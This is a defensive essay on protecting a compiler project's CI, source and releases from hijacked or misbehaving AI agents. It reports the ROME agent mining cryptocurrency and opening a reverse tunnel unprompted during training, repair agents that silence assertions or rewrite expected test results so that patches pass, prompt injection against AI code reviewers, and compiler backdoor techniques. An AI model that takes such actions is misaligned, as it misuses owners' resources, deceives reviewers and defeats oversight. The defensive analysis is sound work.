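Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held potentially malicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, even if they come from a trusted account. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to add a job to more than 13,500 branches, designed to print secrets into its log. Wiz, the security company that investigated, said that every such run it examined in a public repository was still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt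 to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Wiz saw the jobs run in private repositories, which the hold does not cover.

Other campaigns got past it. On 8 and 9 October, attackers used about 1,900 hijacked accounts to plant another secret-stealing job in about 28,000 repositories. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub began blocking that job on 9 October. In November, a different program that came through 4,837 compromised accounts ran in more than 1,800 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). GitHub evidently recognizes some malicious jobs but misses others until it has studied them.

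These attackers wanted credentials, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that some of the accounts in the Gheist campaign were also used for mining. The campaigns are relevant here because a stolen account and a hijacked agent look alike to the platform. Both use a valid token to submit a job that the account's owner did not want. A miner could be even harder for the hold to detect, since it need not touch a secret and could run inside an ordinary test program.

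### An agent that mined during training

In 2025 an AI agent mined cryptocurrency without being prompted to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of the agent, ROME, a model for programming and similar tasks that its developers ran on Alibaba Cloud. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. ROME could call tools and execute code during these attempts.

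The cloud provider's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations returned at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions itself.

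The developers found that ROME had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. In another case, it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the cloud to an outside address that could let someone outside reach back in. Neither was necessary for its assigned tasks. The developers attribute both to reinforcement learning and describe them as side effects of an agent's freedom to use tools.

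*Let It Flow* does not name the coin or say how much ROME mined, for how long, in how many episodes or for whose wallet. It also doesn't say who controlled the address at the other end of the tunnel, and it includes none of the logs. The developers checked that the prompts did not request mining, but an agent also reads files and installs packages, and the paper does not rule out that one of these contained mining software or instructions. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can mine without an instruction from its operator, but weaker evidence that ROME came up with the idea unaided.

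ROME's case is a reason to limit what the runner can do as well as what the agent reads, even though most CI runners have no graphics processors and a production agent differs from a model in the middle of reinforcement learning, which tries many unusual actions.

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone hijacking an AI agent through planted text and using it to mine cryptocurrency on a CI runner. The most similar campaigns had other aims. Elastic Security Labs' *CI/CD pipeline abuse* describes HackerBot-Claw, an automated attack in February 2026 that scanned public repositories for unsafe CI jobs. The attack used five techniques, including prompt injection against Claude-based code reviewers. Its worst result was the takeover of the repository for Trivy, a security scanner, which led to the exposure of 33,000 secrets.

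The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because a project may stop an odd job without finding out what started it, and few would publish such an incident. But mining may also be rare because it earns only a few cents a day, far less than a token that can publish software is worth. Theft and tampering are therefore probably more likely than mining. Limits on mining are still worthwhile because most are easy to apply and some also help against the other attacks.

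### Approval, quotas and time limits

Requiring approval for outsiders' jobs still helps against outsiders who submit malicious jobs, but it does not help once an agent with a shell has started work. A project should also make sure the agent's account cannot approve jobs, including ones the platform has held as suspicious, because a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own mining job.

Limits on running time work particularly well against mining because a miner earns only while it runs. Theft takes much less time. The attackers in November's campaign removed their changes within a minute, then deleted the run and its logs.

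The time limit should be based on how long the agent's jobs normally take. Suppose Alder's repair jobs usually finish in 25 minutes and the slowest takes 40. A limit of one hour leaves room for a slow build. A limit on each job is not enough, because a hijacked agent could start another job as soon as the last one ended. Alder therefore allows at most two agent jobs at once and 20 a day. At worst, Alder would lose 20 runner-hours a day, which cost $9 at Morin's price of 45 cents an hour, and the attacker would earn about one cent.

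Time limits on CI jobs must be set on the platform or the runner. Many projects set them in the file that defines their CI jobs, which an agent that can push a commit may be able to change. GitLab lets an administrator set a maximum time on the runner itself, which a project's file cannot extend. A maintainer can test this by having the agent's account submit a job that requests a longer limit and then only waits. The runner should stop the job at the administrator's maximum.

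The agent should have its own CI quota. If it shares one with the human developers, a miner that uses up the quota also stops the developers' CI until the next month or until somebody buys more time. An attacker could do this deliberately.

### Disposable runners

A time limit ends the job, but if the project reuses the machine, a miner can keep running in the background or start again with the next job. A disposable runner prevents this because the project creates a fresh machine for each job and destroys it afterwards.

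A separate virtual machine for each job is a stronger barrier than a container, and the project should delete the whole virtual machine when the job ends. Many runners put each job in a container, which separates the job's files and processes from the rest of the machine but shares the machine's operating system. A job that can control the software managing the containers can often get out of its own. On 19 October, one variant of the Gheist tool gained a job that did this on self-hosted runners. It used the container software Docker to reach the host's files and searched them for credentials. Wiz described the job as buggy, but the attackers had clearly noticed that such machines are worth searching.

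Disposable runners are slower for a compiler project because each one starts without the packages and partial builds that a permanent machine would have kept. Alder can put the packages into the image from which it creates the machines, and let agent jobs read a cache that only trusted jobs can write to. To check that nothing survives between jobs, a maintainer can run a job that leaves behind a harmless file and a sleeping process, then look for both in the next job.

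A disposable machine does not shorten the mining itself. If a job may run for six hours, the miner can use all six.

### Egress allow-lists

A cryptominer earns the attacker money only if it can receive work from a mining pool and send back results. An egress allow-list, which lets a runner connect only to named outside addresses, can therefore keep the attacker from earning anything even if the miner starts.

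A list of forbidden addresses is a much weaker defense than an allow-list. PURPLEURCHIN's miners connected to the operation's own relay, which passed messages to public mining pools and kept the attacker's wallet addresses off the runners. An allow-list would have blocked this traffic because it would not have included the relay, but a firewall that blocked every known pool would have let it through.

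Something outside the runner has to enforce the list, because an agent with full control of its machine could change a firewall there. Whatever enforces the list also has to block connections, not just report them. In ROME's case, the firewall raised the alarm, but *Let It Flow* states that the agent still established and used its tunnel.

The list is hard to keep short because an agent that repairs a compiler needs to reach the repository, a source of packages and the model. Alder can shorten it by splitting the work into stages. The first stage downloads a fixed set of packages from a mirror that the project controls, and then the build and the tests run without network access. The agent's messages to the model go through a separate program that can connect only to the model's provider. If a test needs a network, it can run against a server on the same machine.

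Attackers can also send data through any address on an allow-list. The Gheist attackers sent stolen secrets out through GitHub's own interface, so an allow-list that included GitHub would not have stopped them. Allow-lists work better against mining, which requires continuous communication with a mining pool. An attacker might build a relay through a permitted site, but this would take a lot of effort for very little money.

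A maintainer can test the list by having an agent job try to contact an outside server that the project owns. The test should cover direct connections to IP addresses as well as domain names, since some filters check only names.

### Separate pools for agent jobs

The agent's jobs should run on their own runners, so that developers' builds and releases continue as usual if someone does get a miner running. The project can also set stricter network rules and time limits for these runners without affecting people's work.

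The separation fails if the agent can choose where its jobs run. CI files often specify a runner by label, so a hijacked agent that can edit the file could request one of the ordinary machines. Alder avoids this by sending the repair bot's patches to a separate copy of the repository. The administrators connect only the agent runners to that copy, so no label in its CI files can select an ordinary machine.

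Agents that only comment may need no runner pool, but the bots most useful to a compiler project tend to need a lot of computation, including the two that Duggal was willing to accept. One would bisect regressions. It would find the change that introduced a fault by building a version halfway between a good and a bad one, then repeating this on the half that contains the fault. For a range of 1,000 changes, it would have to build GHC about ten times. The other would shorten reproducers by repeatedly compiling variants of a stranger's program, and would post the result once a deterministic system had verified it. Both would have good reason to keep a machine busy for hours, and the second would run strangers' code by design.

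### Detecting a miner among compilers

Full processor load is normal on a compiler project's runners, although on most office computers a full load all night would be a strong sign of mining. Developers set up builds to use every core so that they get results quickly. Suppose Alder runs 500 jobs a day, and 200 of them keep the processors above 90% load for more than ten minutes. An alarm at that level would go off 200 times on an ordinary day and 201 times on a day with one miner, so people would soon ignore it. An attacker could also stay below the threshold by setting the miner to use half the cores.

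Processor load is more informative when a maintainer knows what the job should be doing. A build writes files and log messages as it goes, and its load drops when it links the finished program or waits for a slow test. A miner tends to keep a steady load and writes almost nothing to disk. So a job that uses many hours of processor time but produces no files is worth checking, as is one that takes much longer than other jobs of the same kind. These signs are imperfect, because a compiler bug can also make the compiler run forever and produce nothing, which a project that tests reproducers will see regularly.

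High load is a good signal of mining when an agent does not compile code. A review bot spends most of its time waiting for the model to answer, so its runner should be nearly idle, and ten minutes of full load would be hard to explain. Giving each kind of agent a separate runner pool makes it possible to compare a runner's load with what is normal for that kind of agent.

Network traffic is the better signal for the repair bot. If the build stage is supposed to have no network access, even one attempted connection is worth investigating. Miners exchange little data, so the alarm should depend on the connection's destination, not its volume. ROME's developers found their problem through network traffic, and they could connect it with the agent because they had also kept timed records of its tool calls. A compiler project needs both network and tool-call records, with synchronized clocks, to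 tell whether a hijacked agent or something else started a miner.

Those records should be stored where the agent's account cannot delete them. In both the Gheist and November campaigns, the attackers deleted the runs that could have exposed them. Help Net Security notes that the only trace left was often a missing number in the list of runs.

Some tools examine the job instead of the machine. Li and colleagues, who counted the mining on 11 platforms, built CijScan, which looks for signs of mining in CI configurations and logs. This can catch attackers who put the miner in a configuration file, but attackers know that platforms look there. PURPLEURCHIN gave its jobs random names and started its miner from a program written for Node.js, a common JavaScript platform. Morin thought this was meant to avoid detection. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub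 Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* also reports miners on GitHub's Windows runners that used various techniques to keep GitHub from disabling them.

Elastic's researchers have released a detector that checks proposed changes to CI files. It uses fixed rules to search for more than 50 suspicious features, then has Claude assess the change and the search results. Its examples include 19 malicious changes and only four harmless ones, so they are little help in estimating how many false alarms a busy project would get. An attacker may also have written the text that Claude reads, and HackerBot-Claw has already tried to manipulate language models that review changes. A project could have a person review any change that matches the fixed rules, whatever Claude concludes. The detector would not catch a miner that an agent started from its shell, because that does not change any CI file.

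*Ambush from All Sides* (2024) also describes Cijitter, a tool Li and colleagues built that inserts delays into suspicious jobs so that mining work is finished too late. Mining pools need results for the current batch of transactions, and on Monero's network a new batch starts about every two minutes. Results for an earlier batch are usually worthless. Because a delayed build still produces a correct compiler, Cijitter can be used on a job even when the suspicion is weak.

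Delays are attractive for a compiler project because a false alarm slows a legitimate job instead of stopping it. But delays would distort the results of any job that measures the speed of the compiler or the code it generates, so the project would have to exempt those jobs and monitor them another way.

Alder can test its alarms with a harmless program that keeps every core busy, writes no files and tries to contact a server that is not on the allow-list. The firewall should refuse the connection, the alert should reach a named person, and the runner should end the job at its limit. If a miner triggers a real alert, that person should stop all the agent's jobs and save the logs before anyone rebuilds the runner.

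## Keeping malicious code out of compiler source, tests and reproducers

Time limits and network rules do little against tampering, because a malicious patch can be a few lines long and needs no more computation than a legitimate one. Reviewers and tests have to stop it instead, and how closely people read the code depends on where it is. A change to the optimizer usually goes to someone who knows that part of the compiler. Reviewers are more likely to skim changes to expected test results, since one reworded error message can alter hundreds of them. Developers often run a reproducer before anyone has read it, to check whether the bug is real.

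### How a wrong optimization passes for an honest bug

An optimizing compiler rewrites programs to make them faster without changing their results. Each kind of rewrite is safe only under certain conditions. If the compiler applies one when those conditions don't hold, the compiled program can behave differently from its source code. Compiler developers call this a miscompilation.

Compilers have so many accidental bugs that one more arouses little suspicion. In 2015, the widely used open-source C compiler GCC had about 3,200 open bugs of the top three priorities, though many could not cause a miscompilation. That count comes from *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs*, in which Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr showed what an attacker could do with a single bug.

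The researchers chose a bug that somebody else had already found in Clang 3.3, which made the compiler get certain arithmetic wrong. They then wrote a patch for sudo, the Unix program that lets selected users act as administrator. The patch supposedly improved sudo's debugging messages, and its C code was correct. But when Clang 3.3 compiled it, sudo ignored its list of permitted users and let any user become administrator.

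The patched program built without warnings and passed all its tests. Bauer and his co-authors used a verification tool to prove that the new source was equivalent to the old. A reviewer who read only the source could have complained that the patch was needlessly complicated, but the source had no security flaw to find. The same source compiled with GCC or a later Clang produced a sudo that worked properly.

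In that demonstration, the attacker only had to find an existing compiler bug. Bauer and colleagues mention that the attacker could also create one by submitting a bad patch to the compiler, but they set this aside because it would make almost anything possible. That second route is the one that matters for an agent with access to a compiler's source. A hijacked repair bot could contribute the bug, and months later the attacker could send another project a harmless-looking patch that triggers it, so neither project's reviewers would see both changes.

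An attacker can also escape suspicion after the bug is found, because the developer who discovers it will probably fix it and close the ticket, as with any other miscompilation. The sudo backdoor would have gradually disappeared as people stopped using Clang 3.3, and its author could have kept contributing to security software with a good reputation.

Some compiler changes are harmful without being bugs. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so a compiler may assume that a program never performs them. Many programs perform them anyway, and work until a new optimization relies on that assumption. Cuoq (2013), in *Attack by Compiler*, pointed out that a malicious compiler developer could use such changes to expose flaws in other people's programs and plausibly deny any bad intent. Even if someone has thoroughly audited one of those programs, including its machine code,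 they won't audit it again for every new compiler.

Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, found the same kind of problem in several standard optimizations that others had formally proved correct. These optimizations preserve what a program computes but can break a security guarantee in its source code. For example, a compiler may delete the instructions that wipe a password from memory, because the program never reads that memory again. A reviewer therefore has to check what existing programs rely on, as well as whether the optimization is correct.

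### Checks on compiler source

In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr advised compiler developers to fix known miscompilations quickly, consider adding the fixes to older releases still in use, and search for new miscompilations with fuzzers, which generate large numbers of random tests. He advised maintainers of other software to be suspicious of convoluted patches and consider rewriting them. Rewriting would probably have defeated the sudo backdoor, which depended on an odd combination of operations that no maintainer would have had reason to keep. Regehr still guessed that most backdoors of this kind, if any exist, will never be detected.

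Translation validation is a stronger check. A validator compares a program before and after an optimization and tries to prove that both versions behave the same way, or to find an input on which they differ. Translation validation was still a research problem in 2015, but LLVM developers can now use a validator called alive-tv for the middle part of their compiler, where most general optimizations happen. For a given program, alive-tv covers all the inputs it can analyze, but it only checks the programs someone gives it.

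A project without a validator can compare the results of different builds instead. Cadar, Pina and Regehr (2015), in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, proposed building a program with several compilers and running the versions side by side. This is easy if the program only writes a text file and harder if it is a server, and it fails if all the compilers have the same bug. Many languages have only one serious compiler, but its developers can compare the proposed version with the last release, or compile the same program with and without optimization.

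In the comments below his post, Regehr also described building an entire Linux distribution twice, with two compilers that differ by one patch, and inspecting every difference in the machine code. He had old bug fixes in mind, but a maintainer could do the same with a proposed change and a few hundred popular packages. If the author says the change affects a rare case but it alters thousands of functions, the maintainer should ask why. As Regehr acknowledged, many of the differences may be harmless, and someone has to look through them.

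### XZ Utils: a payload among the test files

XZ Utils consists of compression tools and a library that many Linux programs use. In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in it. After GitHub disabled the project's repository, Patrakov (2024) reposted Freund's account with working links in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

Most of the malicious code was disguised inside two compressed files in the test directory, one of which was labelled as corrupt. A compression library needs corrupt files to test how it handles them, and a reviewer can't read such a file to see what else it contains. In version 5.6.0, no test used either file.

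The attacker put the trigger in the release archives, which Linux distributions download to build their packages. A build script in the archives contained an extra line, missing from the repository, that started a chain of steps to extract the hidden code and build it into the library. This happened only in Debian or RPM package builds on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux with GCC and its usual linker. Ordinary CI jobs that built XZ from the repository would therefore have produced a clean library and passed.

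On Debian and several other distributions, the ssh server, which handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly. Inside the server, the backdoor intercepted a step in checking login keys. Freund had not worked out exactly what it did, but thought it would likely let someone in without permission. He noticed it because ssh logins were using too much processor time (a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3) and because a memory-checking tool reported errors. The committer had been discussing "fixes" for those errors on various mailing lists, so Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into the committer's system.

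No AI agent has been reported to be involved, but an agent that can add test files could plant a payload the same way. Most compiler tests are plain source code, so a binary file stands out more than it would in a compression library. Alder accepts a binary test file only with a readable recipe for making it. For a corrupt file, the recipe might start with a valid file and change one specified byte. CI follows the recipe and checks that the result matches the submitted file.

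Alder also has a script that lists test files no test uses, and it builds its releases from a copy of the source without the test directory. Building without that directory would have left the XZ trigger with nothing to extract. Neither measure would have exposed the extra line in the release archive, because finding it requires checking what the project ships as well as its repository.

### Changing the expected result

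An attacker can also exploit a test case without hiding code in it. Suppose a change makes the compiler produce wrong programs, and an existing test would catch this. If the same change edits the test's expected result to match the wrong output, CI passes.

This edit looks routine because compiler developers change expected results all the time. Their test suites often have a command that replaces every stored result with the compiler's current output, which saves hours after someone improves an error message. An agent assigned to make CI pass might run that command without an attacker telling it to, and the change would look the same as if one had.

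The remedy is a CI job that runs the main branch's tests, with their original expected results, against the proposed compiler. The job's definition must also come from the main branch so that the proposed change can't alter it. The job will fail for many legitimate changes, so it should output a list of differences for a person to approve.

The list is easier to review if it separates the compiler's own messages from the output of compiled programs. Messages change often, but a program that printed 72 last year should almost always print 72 this year, so any difference in program output needs an explanation. The list should also include tests that the change has deleted, limited to certain platforms or marked as expected to fail, because each of these hides a wrong result too.

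### A worked example

Suppose Alder's language has an eight-bit number type whose values run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around, so 255 + 1 gives 0. The optimizer saves two operations by replacing (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x. It may do this only where it can prove that x is below 128, because doubling 128 or more wraps around. For x = 200, doubling gives 400, which wraps to 144, so the original expression gives 72 rather than 200.

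A hijacked agent proposes a patch that removes this safety condition. One of Alder's tests prints (200 × 2) ÷ 2 and expects 72, so the agent also changes the expected result to 200 and describes the old one as a mistake. A hurried reviewer may well agree, since doubling 200 and then halving it ought to give 200.

Some programs use this calculation as a safety check. Before storing *n* items of two bytes each, a program might double *n*, halve the result and stop if it doesn't get *n* back. With the safety condition gone, the compiler assumes that the result always equals *n* and removes the check. If someone then sends 200 items, the program reserves 144 bytes and writes 400. The last 256 bytes overwrite whatever was next in memory, and attackers can often use this kind of error to take control of a program.

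| Check | Does it catch the patch? |
|---|---|
| Build the compiler and run the edited tests | No, everything passes |
| Run the main branch's tests with their original results | Yes: the test expects 72 and gets 200 |
| Run the test program with and without optimization | Yes: it prints 200 with optimization and 72 without |
| Translation validation | Yes: for x = 128, the result is 0 before the rewrite and 128 after it |
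| Random testing | Probably: half of all values of x expose the fault, but the generated program has to double and halve a number |
| Compare the machine code of popular packages | Yes, if someone examines the differences and notices the missing checks |
| Review by a person who knows the optimizer | Probably, because the change visibly deletes a condition |
| Review by an AI model | Uncertain, especially if the attacker can plant text that the model reads |

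A subtler patch would keep the condition but loosen it from "below 128" to "at most 128". The existing test would still print 72, so the agent would not have to change its expected result, and the job that runs the original tests would not catch the patch. The rewrite would go wrong only when x is 128, in programs whose upper limit for x is exactly 128. In a 64-bit version of the rule, only one of 18 billion billion values would be bad. Random testing would almost never hit it, although good fuzzers deliberately try values at the edges. An attacker would need a program with that exact limit but could contribute one, as with the sudo patch.

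Even a validator would miss this version unless one of the programs it examined had that limit. Alder therefore requires two tests for every safety condition, one just inside the limit and one just outside it. The reviewer writes the second test if the author is an agent. Writing it also makes the reviewer work out where the limit should be, which is the surest way to notice that the patch has moved it.

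### Reproducers that run during compilation

In many languages, compiling a stranger's program can be unsafe even if the developer never runs it. According to the *Safe Haskell* chapter of the manual for GHC, a Haskell compiler, Template Haskell can execute code during compilation, including code that reads files or contacts other machines. GHC also has options that run other programs while it compiles, such as a custom preprocessor that rewrites the source first.

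Rust has two similar features. Procedural macros are Rust code that runs during compilation and generates more code. Build scripts are programs that Rust's build tool, Cargo, runs before it compiles a package. Code editors that check a project for errors in the background may run both, so just opening a stranger's project in an editor can run the stranger's code.

These features have legitimate uses, and the compiler is working as designed when they run. An attacker who sends a malicious reproducer therefore doesn't need to find a flaw in the compiler, and updating it doesn't help.

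The GHC manual recommends compiling unread source code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, or as a user with very few permissions. It also recommends turning on GHC's Safe mode from the command line, where the source file can't turn it off. Safe mode forbids Template Haskell, which helps when compiling a stranger's ordinary program. But a developer reproducing a Template Haskell bug has to allow Template Haskell, so only the sandbox or the restricted user account protects them.

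### What LLVM treats as a security issue

Compiling a plain C file normally doesn't run any of its code, but a carefully malformed file may trigger a memory error in the compiler and make it run code chosen by the attacker. LLVM's developers have decided not to treat this as a security issue.

*Improve description of what is considered a security issue* (Beyls, 2025) set out LLVM's current rule, adopted on 17 July 2025. An issue is "security-sensitive" if it may need coordinated disclosure, meaning that people should first report it privately so the developers can prepare a fix. Faults that a malicious input file causes in LLVM's language front ends, analyzers, optimizers or code generators do not qualify. The stated reasons are that nobody has hardened these parts against such files, and that people who build untrusted code usually also run tools such as `make`, which can do harm more easily.

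Most miscompilations are ordinary bugs, but people should report one privately as a security issue if there are clear signs that it makes the compiled program much easier to exploit. The previous version of the document listed no security-sensitive parts. The change came out of the LLVM Security Response Group's *Improving documentation of what is considered a security issue in LLVM*, a public discussion in which someone asked about an optimization that deletes a buffer length check. A group member could recall only one similar report, from 2021, in about five years. LLVM disclosed 15 reports in 2022 and judged five of them to be security issues. One of the five was a miscompilation that could overwrite a function's return address, which determines where the program continues when the function ends.

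Another participant objected that, for any given miscompilation, someone could probably write an artificial program that it would make exploitable, so LLVM could not treat every miscompilation as a security issue. This is a fair reason for a narrow rule, because a small group would otherwise have to handle hundreds of reports in private. But Bauer and his co-authors wrote more or less such a program when they modified sudo. Under the rule, most miscompilations go into the public tracker with a reproducer, where an attacker can read them before anyone has fixed them. The main protection is to fix them quickly, as Regehr advises.

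The rule specifies where to report a bug and does not guarantee that compiling a stranger's file is safe. Both drafts in the discussion included a sentence recommending an external sandbox for untrusted inputs, but the adopted text leaves it out. A project whose agent compiles files from a bug tracker has to provide its own sandbox and should not expect LLVM to treat an escape from the compiler as an emergency.

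### Handling a stranger's reproducer

Alder handles every reproducer from outside the project in the same way, whether a person or an agent is working on the bug:

1. The file stays plain text until it reaches a disposable virtual machine. Nobody opens it in an editor that compiles code in the background.
2. The machine has no tokens, no network access and no permission to write to the build cache. It also has limits on time and memory, because a reproducer may legitimately make the compiler use all the memory it can get. If the program needs packages, an earlier stage downloads fixed versions of them. A log records attempted connections, since a program that demonstrates a type-checking bug has no reason to contact a server.
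3. An agent minimizes the program. It runs on a different machine, sends in one variant at a time and receives the compiler's exit status and a limited amount of output. The output is untrusted because the stranger's code may have printed it. A fixed script checks that each variant causes the original fault, since a shortened program can easily crash the compiler for some other reason.
4. A script with no model in it compiles the final version on a fresh machine, several times, with a recorded compiler version and recorded options. The fault should appear each time. If an older compiler lacks the bug, the script checks that the program works there.
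5. A person reads the result before it enters the test suite. She rejects file access, network access, unexplained binary data and code that runs during compilation, unless the bug is about one of these. She also removes comments that came from the stranger.

The fourth step makes it acceptable to use a model in the third. If the agent claims that a shortened program still triggers the bug, the script can check that claim independently. The script can't establish that the program does nothing else, so the fifth step needs a person. Minimizing the program makes the review practical, because a person can read every line of a short program, whereas a whole application would take days.

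Removing comments matters because a test case stays in the repository for years. An instruction planted in a comment would otherwise become part of the project's source, where later agents might trust it more than one in a bug report. Names and strings can also contain instructions, so Alder's maintainers rename the variables in a reproducer and replace any strings the bug doesn't depend on.

To test the procedure, a maintainer can submit a reproducer that tries, during compilation, to read a dummy token and contact a server the project owns. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

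### Duggal's two bots

The two bots Duggal was willing to accept in the discussion Jakobi started would do tedious work and produce answers that other people could easily check. They are a better argument for automation in a compiler project than a general-purpose assistant is.

The first would find the change that introduced a regression. Duggal acknowledged that an ordinary script could in principle do this. But the script often stops because an old version needs different tools or a particular change doesn't build on its own, and someone has to make an adjustment. A model could make these adjustments and save a developer an afternoon of restarting builds.

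The bot's answer is only the identifier of one change, so a script can check it. The script should build the compiler from the original source just before and just after that change, then run the reproducer on both builds. If the fault appears only in the second build, the answer is probably right, no matter what happened during the search. If the bot had to modify the source to make it compile, a person should read the modification, because the bot might have introduced the fault that way.

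An attacker could try to use the bot to cast suspicion on a good change. He might write a reproducer that detects the compiler's version and reports a false failure from a certain version onward, hoping the maintainers will revert a security fix. The two builds would appear to confirm the bot's answer, so a developer should read the reproducer and understand the fault before reverting anything.

The second bot would minimize reproducers, as in Alder's procedure. Conventional tools already do some of this by deleting parts of a program and checking whether the fault remains. A model may do better where deletion alone is not enough, such as when it has to replace a large library with a ten-line imitation. This bot's output is riskier than the first bot's because developers will compile it on their own computers, but it is still short enough to read.

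Neither bot needs permission to change the source. A fixed program can post their results as comments and attach the minimized file, and both bots can run in the disposable machines that Alder uses for strangers' code.

### How well a repair agent does

A bot that fixes bugs is more ambitious, and no script can fully check its fixes. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between passing the tests and being correct. Its agent, llvm-autofix-mini, is built to repair bugs in LLVM's middle end. The agent reproduces the bug, examines the compiler with a debugger, works out a cause, then edits the code and runs tests until they pass. It can edit only the relevant part of LLVM.

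The agent was tested on 229 bugs that LLVM's developers had fixed since August 2024. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, it produced patches that passed all the tests for 118 bugs, or 51.5%. Each attempt took about 16 minutes and cost about 60 cents. An experienced LLVM developer then reviewed the 118 patches and rejected 72 of them, so the agent had correctly fixed only 46 bugs, or 20.1%.

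Many of these patches dealt with the symptom of a bug and not its cause. Compilers contain thousands of assertions, internal checks that stop the compiler when something has gone wrong. LLVM had about 17,000 in 2015. When an assertion failed, the models sometimes changed the assertion or made the code return before reaching it. In other cases they changed when an optimization runs so that it skipped the reported program, or wrote a fix that worked only for the programs in the tests.

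Zheng and colleagues note that bypassing a faulty optimization often leaves the compiler correct and only makes the compiled programs slower. Weakening an assertion is a greater security concern because the compiler may then continue running with bad internal data. None of the models was trying to do harm, but a reviewer can't tell from a patch that weakens an assertion whether the agent took a shortcut or followed an attacker's instruction, and should reject the patch either way.

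The reviewer accepted 29 of the 91 crash patches that passed the tests, or about a third, but 17 of the 27 passing patches for miscompilations, or nearly two thirds. This is probably because an agent can stop a crash by silencing an assertion, whereas alive-tv checks whether the compiled program is still correct. Stronger automatic checks can therefore reduce the reviewer's work, even though miscompilations were harder for the agent to fix.

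GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models probably repair more bugs. One developer reviewed all the patches, so the figure for acceptable patches depends on that person's judgement. The reviewer found a few of the agent's patches better than the ones LLVM had adopted. Given these results, Alder should treat a passing patch as a suggestion. Its repair bot may add tests, but the fixed program that checks its patches rejects any patch that changes an existing expected result or edits an assertion. If the old result or assertion was wrong, a maintainer can change it by hand.

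### How much a human reviewer can catch

All of these procedures end with a person reading code, and there is little good evidence on how often that person would notice a malicious change. Reviewers do find honest mistakes, as fewer than half of the LLVM developers' own fixes in Zheng's collection got through review without further corrections. Those fixes averaged 17 changed lines, so a malicious patch doesn't have to be unusually short to look normal. LLVM lets a contributor commit a patch once one reviewer has approved it, which leaves a single person to notice anything wrong.

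In the best-known experiment on malicious patches, described in a 2021 paper, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux kernel maintainers "hypocrite commits", small patches that fixed a minor problem but introduced a security flaw. Wu and Lu argued that such an attack was feasible. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later examined the patches and concluded that the kernel's reviewers had rejected or ignored all the faulty ones. Kernel developers objected to being experimented on without their consent, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

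The experiment is weak evidence for either side because it involved only a handful of patches. It also couldn't measure malicious changes that had already been merged unnoticed. The XZ Utils attack is a better guide to the worst case. The attacker had a trusted position, put most of the code where no reviewer could read it, and was caught because logins were slow.

A hijacked agent combines some of these advantages. Its patches come from an account the maintainers know, and it can write a plausible explanation for each one. It can also produce many more patches than a person could, which wears reviewers down, so limiting the number of open patches is a security measure as well as a courtesy to reviewers. Alder's reviewers also see the list of changed results before the agent's explanation, and a change to the optimizer needs a second reviewer who did not request the change.

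## Checking the compiler that is released

Reviewers read a compiler's source code, but users install a binary that almost nobody reads. An earlier version of the same compiler usually builds that binary, and anything wrong with the earlier version can affect the new one. A backdoor may therefore survive in a project's releases after the maintainers have deleted it from the source.

### Why deleting the malicious code may not be enough

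Alder's developers, like GHC's, write their compiler in the language it compiles. They use the version 7 binary to build version 8, and the version 8 binary to build version 9. Suppose a hijacked agent gets malicious code into version 8, and the maintainers find and delete it from the source before they build version 9. They still build version 9 with the version 8 binary, so the malicious code runs while they build the repaired compiler.

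Most faults disappear at this point. A fault lasts longer only if it makes each compiler insert the fault into the next one. For example, the source of version 9 restores the safety condition that the patch removed from Alder's optimizer, but the version 8 binary may have dropped some checks from version 9's own machine code. If the maintainers rebuild version 9 with the new version 9 binary, the result will usually be sound.

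### Thompson's backdoor

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to write such a fault on purpose, using the Unix C compiler as its example. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave it as his Turing Award lecture.

He began with an old programming puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist, and they can include any amount of other code, which they also print.

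He then showed that a compiler's binary can contain information that its source no longer does. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source translates `\n` as `\n` without giving the character's number, which works because the binary that compiles the source already contains the number. To add `\v`, the vertical tab, a developer has to write its number, 11, in the source once, build the compiler and install it. The developer can then replace the 11 with `\v`. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler binary still gets it from the binary that compiled it.

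Thompson did the same with a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that recognized the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this code, so he also added code that recognized the compiler itself and used the self-copying trick to insert both pieces into it. He built this compiler, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then used that binary to compile the clean source got a compiler with the backdoor.

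He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have picked an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that the lower the level, the harder the backdoor is to find.

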